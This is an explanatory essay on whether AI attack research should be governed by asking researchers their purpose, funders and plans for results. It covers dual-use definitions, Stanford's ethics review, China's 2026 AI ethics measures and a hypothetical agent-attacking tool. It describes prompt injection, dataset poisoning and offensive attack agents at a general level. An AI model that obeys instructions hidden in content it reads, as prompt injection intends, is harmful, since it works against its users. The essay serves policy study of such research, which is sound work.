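# Should AI security research be regulated by asking researchers their purpose and funders?

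## What would researchers be asked, and by whom?

AI security research is the study of how AI systems fail, how people attack or misuse them, and how to prevent these problems. Universities, AI companies, specialist testing firms and government institutes do this research. Much of the work consists of attacking a system so that its owner learns of a weakness before criminals do, but criminals can often use the same attack.

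One proposed safeguard would require researchers to state, before or during a project, why they are doing it, who pays or may pay for it, and what will happen to the results. This would be a form of purpose-based oversight, in which permission, access or legal protection depends on why someone does the research, for whom, or with whose money. Conduct rules instead require researchers to do specific things, such as getting the owner's authorisation or keeping a test inside a sealed environment, whatever their reasons for the research.

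### Why the research produces attacks

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, adds that the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and with the developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people use the word for all kinds of AI testing, so a rule that named red-teaming without defining it could be interpreted in many ways.

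*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which researchers fooled image and voice recognition systems with changes too slight for a human to notice. An attacker can also poison a dataset so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read, hoping that the system follows them instead of its user. Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks over many steps.

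Finding a weakness in an AI model usually means producing a working attack, which serves as the evidence. In ordinary software, a researcher can often point to the faulty line of code instead, but an AI model has no such line. Musser and colleagues explain that a model's weaknesses come from the interaction between its training data and training algorithm, and that nobody can test every input a user might give.

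A published attack may also stay useful for a long time. Security researchers customarily tell a software maker about a flaw in private, wait for the fix and then publish. But Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many well-known AI weaknesses have no fix, and that researchers have made little progress against doctored images in over a decade of study. The argument for doing the work anyway is that attackers will do it regardless. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that avoiding it may leave defenders unprepared, though the paper would confine it to secure, well-governed research environments.

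Some AI security research doesn't have this problem. The agenda in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-resistant hardware for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and AI that writes safer code. The proposed questions mainly concern attack research, the narrower part of the field that produces attack methods, tools or demonstrations.

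### What "dual use" means

Attack research is a kind of dual-use research, whose results can serve both protective and harmful ends. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) compare the term's two histories. In export control, a dual-use item has civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, the usual definition comes from the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council, and covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that threaten public health, the environment or national security. Funding from a defence ministry is relevant under the export-control definition, but a tool that any thief could use is dual-use under the Fink definition even if a charity paid for it.

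*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. On that definition the makers' purpose is always benign, so asking about it would not help identify risky research. The harmful purpose belongs to a later user, whom nobody can question yet. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) distinguishes three views, which locate the danger in the object itself, in someone's intention, or in the social setting. He favours the third, with elements of the other two, because it leads to more exact questions about who might misuse a result and who would be harmed. Asking about funders and recipients is one way to learn about that setting.

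### The three questions

Each of the three questions already exists somewhere in practice, usually without the other two.

Researchers would be asked why they are doing the work, and the answer tends to be a paragraph of prose. *xOffense* (2025), which describes an automated system for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that probe a system's defences), has a typical one. The paper says the tool is intended for authorised security assessment, research and training, and not for unauthorised use against real systems. It also concedes that the tool may lower the barrier to attacks, including large-scale exploitation.

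Funder disclosure is a duty to name those who pay for the research, or whom the researchers are asking to pay. How many names this requires depends on how the rule is drafted. Under the *Funding Transparency Statement* of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, researchers whose papers are accepted must publish a list of all outside support for the work from the 36 months before submission, including donated hardware and cloud computing. They must also list other financial relationships that might seem to influence what they wrote. The requirement covers money that has been promised, but not pending or failed applications.

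Most funding statements are short. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on when AI models should refuse security requests, reports partial funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and adds that the views are the authors' own. Gekker and colleagues disclose much more. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they state that several of their paper's recommendations could expand the company's market. The peer reviewers had that statement before they began their review.

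Researchers could be asked what will happen to their results. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is an example of a detailed answer. Under the policy, Transluce tells the developer about a security vulnerability before the public if the vulnerability is clearly defined, could soon cause concrete harm and has a feasible technical fix. The policy treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately, and it preserves Transluce's freedom to publish research on flaws. Outsiders can later check whether researchers kept to a plan like this, but they cannot check a motive in the same way.

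### Where the answers come apart

The stated purpose of a single project can change. In 2005 scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that the team described its work as driven by "historical curiosity" and, in a late revision, added that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Both may well have been true, but a reviewer who had asked at the start might have recorded a different answer from the one in print.

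Intended use and actual use differ more sharply. The makers of HexStrike AI, an open-source platform that connects AI agents to more than 150 security tools, presented it as a tool for authorised red-teaming. Soon after its release, The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers were trying to use it to exploit recently disclosed flaws. This was foreseeable, since older tools had also been misused. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) reports that in one week police flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries over criminal use of unlicensed copies of the red-teaming product.

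Researchers cannot foresee some uses of their tools. An attack agent consists of a model and the software around it, and users can swap the model after release. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, imagine a maker who builds in the best available safeguards, which a later model then bypasses in a way nobody could have anticipated. They doubt that the maker deserves the blame. The makers of cochise, one such agent, have already reported a 16- to 25-fold improvement with the models that appeared around November 2025. Anyone who honestly described cochise a few months earlier would have described a much weaker tool.

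The funder of research and the recipient of its findings can differ too, as in an older case from outside AI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million to unmask suspects. But according to SecurityWeek's *University's Tor Hacking Research Funded by DoD*, a judge later confirmed that the Department of Defense had funded the research and that the FBI had subpoenaed the information. According to court papers in International Business Times' *Breaking Tor*, the institute had observed one defendant's internet address while operating its own computers on the network.

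In a statement that appears in Threatpost's *Carnegie Mellon Says It Was Subpoenaed-And Not Paid-For Research On Breaking Tor*, the university said one mission of the institute was to find vulnerabilities so that others could correct them. A complete and truthful form might therefore have listed flaw-finding as the purpose and the Defense Department as the funder, and the FBI would not have appeared on it.

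### Who asks, when, and what follows

Several bodies could ask the questions, but Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) that none of them can see the whole path from a research idea to its eventual use. A state can require the questions by law, as China does in its ethics review of research. The ten US state bills on advanced AI covered in Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) regulate developers, not researchers.

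A funder can ask before it releases any money. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes that funders grade proposals for research on deceptive AI systems by risk, with further review and documented safeguards required at the third level or above. A university can ask through its ethics board before the work begins, which is prior review if the researchers must wait for the board's decision. However, Kaffee and colleagues observe that ethical review concentrates on harm to individual research subjects, and a project that tests only software may have no such subjects.

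Conferences and journals question researchers once the work already exists. Security conferences have set ethics requirements for 2026, and *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) used them to assess papers on attack agents. In the life sciences, WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists author declarations among the checks that publishers already use. An AI company can question anyone who wants a model with fewer restrictions. A programme that gives such models to vetted users is called trusted access. Investigators and courts ask questions after harm has occurred.

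Whoever questions researchers early in a project has the most power to change it but knows the least about its possible harms. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language-technology researchers in 2022 and got 48 complete responses, mostly from Europe and North America. Of the respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Those who could say when they considered misuse mostly did so while forming ideas and writing up, and seldom after submission, although harms are often easier to identify once a tool exists. The sample is small and probably drew people interested in the subject. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) describes a similar problem in biology, where many researchers may not recognise that their work could do harm. A researcher who sincerely writes "no risk" on a form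 may simply have missed the risk.

A researcher's answer could be used in several ways. It may only go into a public record for readers to weigh. It may go to a reviewer who can delay or stop the project, or decide whether a company grants access to its model. It may support a legal defence, for example under a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects researchers who meet set conditions from legal action or loss of access. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports on a safe harbour for good-faith AI research, meaning testing that aims to improve security and takes care to avoid harm, as the law or policy in question defines it. In the strictest case, a particular purpose or funder could trigger a ban.

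As the consequences of an answer become more serious, dishonest applicants gain more from a convincing lie, and honest ones may lose more over an awkward funder. Some researchers will then abandon lawful and useful work for fear of sanctions, delay or exposure, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

### An invented project

In a hypothetical project, a university team of four plans to build a tool that automatically finds failures in AI agents. The tool would give an agent an office task, plant misleading material where the agent will encounter it, record whether the agent is misled, and learn from each attack that works. The team expects to produce the tool, a log of the successful attacks, and a paper. It has applied for funding from a public research council, a defence contractor, and the company whose model it will test, but none has replied yet.

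The team would state its purpose as helping developers find and repair failures before attackers exploit them. It would give this same, true answer in all three applications. A reviewer would learn that the team has thought about attackers, and would have a commitment on file to compare with its later conduct. But the reviewer would still not know whether the tool works on other companies' agents, which the team does not know either, or what the tool could do with next year's model.

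Knowing the funders would help somewhat, but each raises a different concern. The contractor might want the log to protect its own agents or to attack someone else's, and its name wouldn't show which. The more likely problem with the AI company is that it would keep embarrassing failures out of the paper for commercial reasons. The research council has no interest in attacking agents or hiding failures, but a tool funded by its grant would be just as dangerous if stolen.

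What the team must declare also depends on how the funder question is worded. If it covers only money received, the team has nothing to declare today. If it also covers requests for funding, the reviewer learns that a defence contractor has already seen the plan, even if the contractor later turns it down. If the company sends no cash but lets the team use its model for free, the team would probably have to declare that on a form as broad as the one at NeurIPS, but not on one that asks only about grants.

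The question about results would distinguish versions of the project that have identical purpose statements. Suppose the council wants the paper and the code published, the contractor wants the log six months before anyone else, and the company wants a veto over publication. A reviewer who saw those terms could object to the veto, or to the release of the code, without guessing at anyone's motives. The question would still leave gaps. The team could report each failure in the log to the company, but Happe and colleagues consider private disclosure practically infeasible for general-purpose attack agents, which target no particular flaw and so leave no single maker to warn. The results could also reach people not listed on the form through a subpoena, a theft or a team member's move to another job.

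How much any of this helps depends on who asks. The council would see the plan before the tool exists and could refuse to fund it, but the contractor might then fund it instead, and the council would learn nothing more about the project. The company could withhold its model, but the team could then switch to one that anyone can download. A conference would see the project only after the tool was finished, and could at most decline to publish the paper.

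## Why ask about purpose and funders?

No government is known to have proposed a rule specifically requiring AI attack researchers to declare their purpose and funders. The case for one comes from academics, most of whom were writing about AI research in general. None of their proposals contains all three questions, so the full argument combines several proposals.

The argument for asking is roughly as follows. Whether an attack tool is dangerous depends on who has it, so inspecting the tool is not enough. Researchers can change a project most easily before it is funded. The funder often decides who gets the results. A signed statement lets others hold someone to account. Researchers who have to answer such questions also tend to redesign their work. The evidence is better for asking early than for asking about purpose or funders.

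### What academics have proposed

"Forbidden knowledge" is an old term for knowledge that is too dangerous to produce or share freely, and Hagendorff (2019) applied it to AI in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*. He worried about fake video, text generators and software that infers people's sexual orientation from photographs. He listed possible controls in order of strictness, each with a likely side effect. Mandatory registration and reporting were near the strict end, and he expected them to push some research into secrecy. He also wanted a state AI agency, comparable to a nuclear or environmental authority, that could monitor the technology and keep some information classified.

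Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose applying biology's dual-use rules to generative AI. They rewrote seven categories that a US biosecurity board drew up to identify worrying experiments. For example, they changed a category about altering which species a germ can infect into one about widening the range of people who can afford to mount an attack. They concluded that research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, belongs under dual-use oversight, though perhaps only through voluntary commitments. The categories describe what research could do and don't mention its purpose or funding.

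Kaffee and colleagues' checklist does include a purpose question. Researchers would confirm that they had stated the intended use of what they made, and say whether anyone could use it for surveillance, military ends, oppression or manipulation. Three more questions cover the resources, training and ethics approval available from their institution. This checklist also has no question about funders. In the survey behind it, 31.8% of respondents said they took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, and only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

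Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that safeguards have to start early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues, including Brenneis, wrote a *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research* for German committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. Germany's federal research ministry funded the project behind the guideline, but the guideline does not place a legal duty on researchers.

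### The tool and its holder

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) observes that a facial recognition system cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber. A reviewer who inspected only the mask could not tell either. Much attack research presents the same difficulty. Code that makes an AI agent disobey its owner looks identical on a tester's computer and on a thief's, so somebody has to ask about the person to tell the two apart.

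Asking researchers their purpose usually won't reveal the harmful one, because it tends to belong to a later user, as Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use implies. Hagendorff assumes that some users will always be ready to exploit whatever is technically possible. Williams-Jones argues that focusing on intent captures only a narrow part of responsibility and misses the risks that arise as research circulates and others repurpose it.

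Supporters can fairly reply that researchers choose some of the people who later hold the tool, by deciding whom to give it to and whether to publish it. But this mainly supports the question about results. A purpose statement would still help a reviewer in the rarer case where the researcher's own plan is the problem, if the researcher states it honestly.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also warn against treating every possible bad use as a reason for concern. Kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to blame the manufacturer. One threshold they suggest is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. A regulator who adopted it would first look at what the tool could do, and question people only if that was worrying. Who holds the tool would then matter most for moderately dangerous tools, since trivial ones don't warrant questions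 and very dangerous ones need strict containment whoever has them.

### Asking before the money arrives

The best-documented example of early questioning is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. Under federal rules, US university ethics boards are supposed to disregard the long-range effects of the knowledge a study produces, so many decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe how they addressed this by adding a separate review that researchers must complete before they receive grant money from a Stanford AI institute.

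Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal, naming the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explaining which design decisions will reduce them. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on only the ones it wants to fund. At least two academics, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most. Some teams only get comments, while others have to reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends refusal. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's web page on the process, *Ethics & Society Review*. The institute makes the final decision.

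In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project.

Bernstein and colleagues chose this moment because researchers have not yet settled on their data, models and methods, and badly want something from the institution. In one case from their interviews, the panel raised concerns about a project's data collection too late for the team to change it, because the team had already finished collecting the data.

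However, early reviewers have little information to judge a project by. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested that assessing risk at the start of research might threaten scientific openness less than restricting publication at the end. But they conceded that early assessment is hard because so much AI research develops general capabilities with many possible uses. Attack research may be somewhat easier to assess, because an attack usually has a known target. The Stanford review partly addresses the lack of early information by reassessing each project every year, as part of the researchers' report to the funder.

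A more damaging objection is that dual-use rules depend largely on governments' power over the research they fund, and the main developers of generative AI do not rely heavily on government support (Grinbaum and Adomaitis). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require a review before granting some scarce resource other than funding, such as permission to hire. That might work in a company that wants it to, but the company would be questioning itself, which is a much weaker check than a university panel questioning an applicant.

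Early questioning is at least practical on a large scale when research is publicly funded. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure in the European Union's former research programme. Every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review. Applicants had to write an ethics annex only if they declared an issue, so they saved some work by answering "no" to every question.

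The Stanford group has since urged the US National Science Foundation to adopt the approach by promoting ethical reflection in its own grantmaking. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Stanford HAI, 2024), Waeiss, Huang and colleagues base this argument on five years of running the review, and also describe the administrative difficulties of setting up such a process. The foundation had asked about research ethics in general, not about AI attack research. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) disagree with a plan to make existing ethics boards address harms to groups, though they share the concerns behind it.

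### The funder and the recipients

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for looking at funders. They argue that AI research turns into military technology through a series of ordinary decisions about whether to accept military money, what to publish and under which licence, and whether to partner with a defence company. Universities leave these decisions to individual researchers, who risk losing money and career prospects if they refuse. Their proposals include a review before an institution accepts a military grant, and a power to block the transfer or deployment of results when there is a credible risk of weaponisation.

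Sahoo and colleagues support this view mainly by comparison with other fields, such as nuclear inspection. They also include a mathematical model in which the power to block works very well, but they assume in it that such a power makes responsibility fully enforceable. The model therefore illustrates their view but adds no evidence for it.

A funder's name is only a rough guide to where results will go. The FBI didn't fund Carnegie Mellon's research on Tor, for example, but obtained the findings by subpoena. Many funders want only a published paper. Supporters could answer that a regulator should also ask for the terms of the grant. There is also evidence that funders can influence what researchers find, which is another reason to ask about them, though it concerns bias more than misuse.

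Limited evidence also suggests that researchers and reviewers seldom raise the subject unless a form requires it. In the 35 seed-grant proposals at Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues found one statement by researchers and one panel response that raised a risk about a particular collaborator. When they asked interviewees about research ethics, only one mentioned research funding sources.

Publication complicates this because anyone can read a published paper. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine when publishing helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the result anyway, or if they could not understand and apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a published method but not to invent it. What researchers release also matters, because less capable attackers benefit from working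 code, while a very capable one may need only the idea.

Publication helps defenders when it tells them something they didn't know or brings more people to work on a solution. But a solution has to exist and be distributable at a reasonable cost. Software flaws often meet both conditions, since a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder and more expensive to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

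Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like the locks. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That attack works because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so they were not arguing that the research should stay secret. They also rejected the excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway, and said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

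This argument concerned the AI of its time, when the best-known worry was fake text. OpenAI had spent much of 2019 releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages. It found minimal evidence of misuse, although Hagendorff doubted that its monitoring could have detected hidden or future uses. The examples also concern AI that attackers use against people, whereas attack research mostly concerns attacks on AI systems, where the balance probably varies more from case to case. A company that hosts its own model can sometimes block a new attack for all its users at once, but it cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

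The useful part of the framework for a regulator is its list of factors, which covers what the researchers release, who could use it, who already knows it and whether a defence exists. The researchers' purpose is not on the list, because their code helps an attacker just as much whether or not they meant well. The funder matters only if it affects who receives the results. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore give a good reason to ask what will happen to the results, but much less reason to ask about purpose or funders.

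### What a signature is worth

A written answer can turn a vague intention into a commitment. One team at Stanford wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the system assuming a teacher would be in the room. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer might use for surveillance. After some discussion, the team made a promise that anyone can check: to explain the privacy features of their design, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

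Sahoo and colleagues think this kind of paperwork often makes things worse. They call it laundering when an institution treats a record of careful deliberation as a substitute for changing the decision. Researchers on a third Stanford project planned to build models for interpreting satellite images and other remote sensing data, and recognised that authoritarian states might use them for mass surveillance. They committed to focusing on sustainability, and argued that such states already had the resources to collect data for their own models. The panel replied that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, but let the project proceed without requiring a response.

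Sahoo and colleagues would respond by giving somebody the power to say no, under thresholds fixed in advance, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. The Stanford panel has a milder version of this power, since it can delay funding and advise against a grant. It backed all 41 projects in its first year. The published results do not show whether this was because its conversations fixed the problems or because it was too polite to refuse anyone.

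A signature could also make one person responsible for too much. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that researchers should not be liable for everything their systems might do, and that responsibility should be shared by everyone from developers to final users. A sensible rule would hold researchers responsible for what they control, such as whom they gave the tool to. A false statement about a funder would clearly breach that rule, but a stranger's misuse of a published tool would not make an honest purpose statement false.

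### Do the questions change the research?

Some of the few figures on this come from the Stanford review. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants and heard from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to. With so few replies, the 58% figure is very uncertain, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

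The interviews, which covered 15 projects, support a more cautious conclusion. Four researchers could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six other researchers expected the review to influence them but could not yet name a change. Writing the statement had some effect by itself. One engineer said the team sat down for two hours to think of bad uses of its technology, to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel.

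These are researchers' own accounts of a process that controlled their funding. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because the review existed. The bigger problem for the present argument is that the statement covered risks and remedies, and did not require researchers to declare their motives or list their funders. The projects that the paper describes in detail were also about tutoring, satellite data and stress, not attacks on AI systems. The results suggest that a conversation with informed colleagues before the money arrives changes some projects, but they provide little evidence about whether a form on purpose and funders would do the same.

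Researchers are also poor judges of their own projects. Early on, many Stanford applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, until the panel began to require a plan for reducing it. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised issues that the researchers had missed. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) likewise argues that scientists' biases and limited knowledge lead them to misjudge the risks of their work, and that they should share the assessment with people who are more likely to be unbiased. If so, much of the benefit of asking comes from having someone else assess the answers, and a regulator that only filed the forms would lose that benefit.

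### Whose purposes are good?

Everything so far depends on a reviewer being able to recognise a good purpose, which Albert and colleagues give reasons to doubt. Security researchers usually treat the attacker as the villain and the system's owner as the victim, but the owner may be a government that uses facial recognition against peaceful protesters.

They describe three kinds of attack that could protect people. Small changes to a photograph can stop software from detecting the faces in it, so a photographer could publish pictures of a protest without exposing the crowd. A second attack reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could help someone find out whether a company had used their face and whether they could sue. A third extracts hidden information from a model, which may be one of the few ways to learn whether a lender's secret model decides by race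 or gender.

By the same reasoning, defensive research can do harm. Albert and colleagues imagine protesters who cover their faces and a state that responds with software that can identify people despite their masks. The protesters then wear patterned clothing and specially printed glasses, and the state starts recognising people by how they walk. The example was speculative in 2020, as they admitted. Still, each piece of defensive research could have had a blameless purpose statement about making recognition more reliable.

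The problem is worst when the research targets the regulator's own systems. A government that runs a surveillance system would judge the purposes of researchers who want to help people evade it, and funder disclosure would tell it who pays them. Hagendorff accepts that intentions are bad only from the perspective of some ethical theory, and that ideas of forbidden knowledge vary with time and culture, but his state agency would still have to choose a perspective.

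Acting only on purposes that almost everyone condemns, such as theft, would not avoid the difficulty, because thieves would not disclose their purpose and reviewers would mostly see contested cases. Sahoo and colleagues propose giving representatives of surveilled communities the same power on a review body as technical experts. They acknowledge that hostile actors might capture such a body.

Albert and colleagues would direct questions about purpose to the buyers of machine-learning systems rather than to researchers. They want companies to check how customers will use the systems they sell, to turn away governments with poor human rights records, and to refuse to harden a system against protesters. They concede that such voluntary measures have struggled to stop abuses in the spyware trade.

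## Which laws already ask these questions?

China has the nearest equivalent in force. Since March 2026, researchers there whose AI work might raise certain ethical risks have had to tell a review committee what the work is for and who funds it, and get the committee's approval. The European Union asks similar questions of researchers who want data from the largest online platforms. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations test whether AI models can produce child abuse imagery. Such testing is otherwise a crime. Only the British scheme is about attacking AI systems, and it covers a narrow range of content. How the Chinese and EU rules would apply to attack research is partly guesswork.

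### China's review committees

Ten government departments issued China's Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial). The Chinese text in *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin from the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院物理研究所), gives the date of issue as 20 March 2026. The rules took effect that day, two weeks before the announcement that Xinhua covered in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial English translation.

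The 2026 Measures adapt the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) wrote for all the sciences. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) takes the lead on AI. Under Article 35, the 2023 rules still apply to anything the 2026 Measures leave out.

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies review their own projects through ethics committees. The 2023 rules require at least seven members, some of them from other institutions. The 2026 Measures also require members with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Neither text requires a member with security experience, so a committee might have to judge an attack tool when none of its members has used one.

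An institution without a suitable committee can use a service centre, an outside body that carries out reviews for others. Researchers who have no institution must commission a qualified centre. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) point out in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* that the older rules also required these researchers to get a review, but from another institution's committee. Some people who find security flaws work alone, and they could struggle to find the centre they are required to use, because local authorities and ministries may set up centres but don't have to.

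### What applicants must hand over

Under Article 12, the project leader submits three things. The longest is a plan of the activity, which must include:

- the research background, purpose and schedule
- legal documents for the institutions involved, details of the personnel, and the sources of funding
- how the algorithms will work, where the data will come from, and how the team will test the system
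- the software or hardware that the team expects to produce, the fields where people might apply it, and its intended users.

The second is an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans to monitor and control them and to respond to emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

This list includes both purpose and funding. It only partly covers the question about results, because naming the expected products and users doesn't necessarily show who gets the findings first or whether anyone can block publication. The 2023 rules come closer, since applicants must declare conflicts of interest and describe how they will announce their results.

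Article 12 is also much vaguer about funding than the NeurIPS rule. Applicants must give their "sources of funding", but the article doesn't define the term or say what period it covers. A Chinese applicant has to guess whether free access to a model or a pending grant application counts.

When a team doing attack research explains its algorithm and tests in the technical part of the plan, it gives the committee a description of the attack, possibly before the target's owner knows about it. The 2023 rules forbid committee members to disclose technical secrets or use them for other purposes. That helps prevent gossip, but a university's ethics office may not be a very secure place to keep plans for attacks.

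### From application to decision

The committee first decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must list them all in one request. At least five members then meet to consider the project. They can invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in it, but the advisers cannot vote.

Within 30 calendar days of accepting the application, the committee must approve the project, send it back for revision and a second review, or refuse it. (The Chinese wording of the middle option means the committee reviews the project again, though Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification".) The committee must explain a refusal and suggest changes when it wants a revision. In complicated cases it can extend the deadline. It must name the new date, but the Measures don't limit how long the extension can be.

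An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. The appeal goes to the same committee or centre, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. The Measures provide no appeal to anyone else. The 2023 rules also sent appeals back to the original committee, but without the three-day limit.

Two or more committee members can give a quicker review to projects whose risks are no higher than those of daily life, small changes in an approved plan, and routine follow-ups. If any reviewer objects, or the reviewers disagree, the project goes to the full committee. An emergency procedure for events such as public emergencies generally takes no more than 72 hours. Security researchers who want to reproduce a new attack while criminals are already using it would need that speed, but it's unclear whether a committee would treat such an attack as an emergency.

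After approval, follow-up reviews generally take place at least once every 12 months, and the committee can suspend or end a project. Between reviews, the project leader must report changes in the risk. This duty is important because an attack agent like cochise can improve sharply when a new model appears, and the next review could be months away.

The Measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 32, violations lead to investigation and punishment under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

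Geopolitechs compares the procedure to an administrative approval, which seems right because projects are reviewed in advance. However, the first reviewer is usually the applicant's own institution, and a company's committee may be reluctant to block a project that its managers want.

### Projects that need a second review

Government-appointed experts must also review three types of project:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
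- models and applications that can sway public opinion, mobilise people or shape social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The institution's committee reviews such a project first. If the project passes, the institution applies for the second review. Centrally owned companies and institutions that belong to a central body apply to a national ministry, and all others apply to the provincial authorities. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, and the committee then makes its decision based on their advice. Follow-up reviews generally come at least every six months. A service centre may not do both the first and second reviews of a project, a safeguard the draft lacked.

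Authorities can skip the expert review if another procedure, such as the registration of generative AI services, already makes ethics a condition. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an explanation by MIIT's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司), presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

Most attack research probably falls outside the list. A tool that tricks office agents isn't a decision-making system for dangerous situations, even if someone could later turn it against one. Research on making chatbots produce political propaganda might count under the second type. The three questions apply most fully to listed projects, whose applicants must also submit everything the 2023 rules require, including the conflict-of-interest declaration and the plan for announcing results.

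### A declared funder, but no test for funders

Article 15 lists six topics for committees to concentrate on: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. The first involves purpose, because the committee must consider whether the project has scientific and social value, whether its goals benefit people, and whether its risks are reasonable given the benefits. The fifth covers the staff's qualifications, but none of the six concerns funding.

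So an applicant has to name the funder but can't tell which funders would be a problem. A committee that disliked a defence contractor's involvement would have to find another reason to refuse. It might argue that the contractor's interest shows who will use the tool, which changes the balance of risks and benefits.

The 2023 rules offer a second route. Their criteria include whether the plan for managing conflicts of interest is reasonable, and money from the company under test is an obvious conflict. That criterion seems to still apply to AI, because 工业和信息化部科技司's explanation describes the 2023 rules as the common foundation that the new ones refine, and Article 15 introduces its headings only as the main points to consider. Article 15 could also be read as replacing the older list. Even if the criterion applies, a conflict-of-interest test would mainly catch bias and wouldn't do much about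 a funder who wants to use the attack.

A funding declaration may still be useful without a criterion for judging it. If an attack tool later turned up in the wrong hands, investigators would know whom to question. But the declaration also gives a committee more discretion, because it can let a funder's unpopularity influence its decision while citing a reason from the official list.

### The missing word "misuse"

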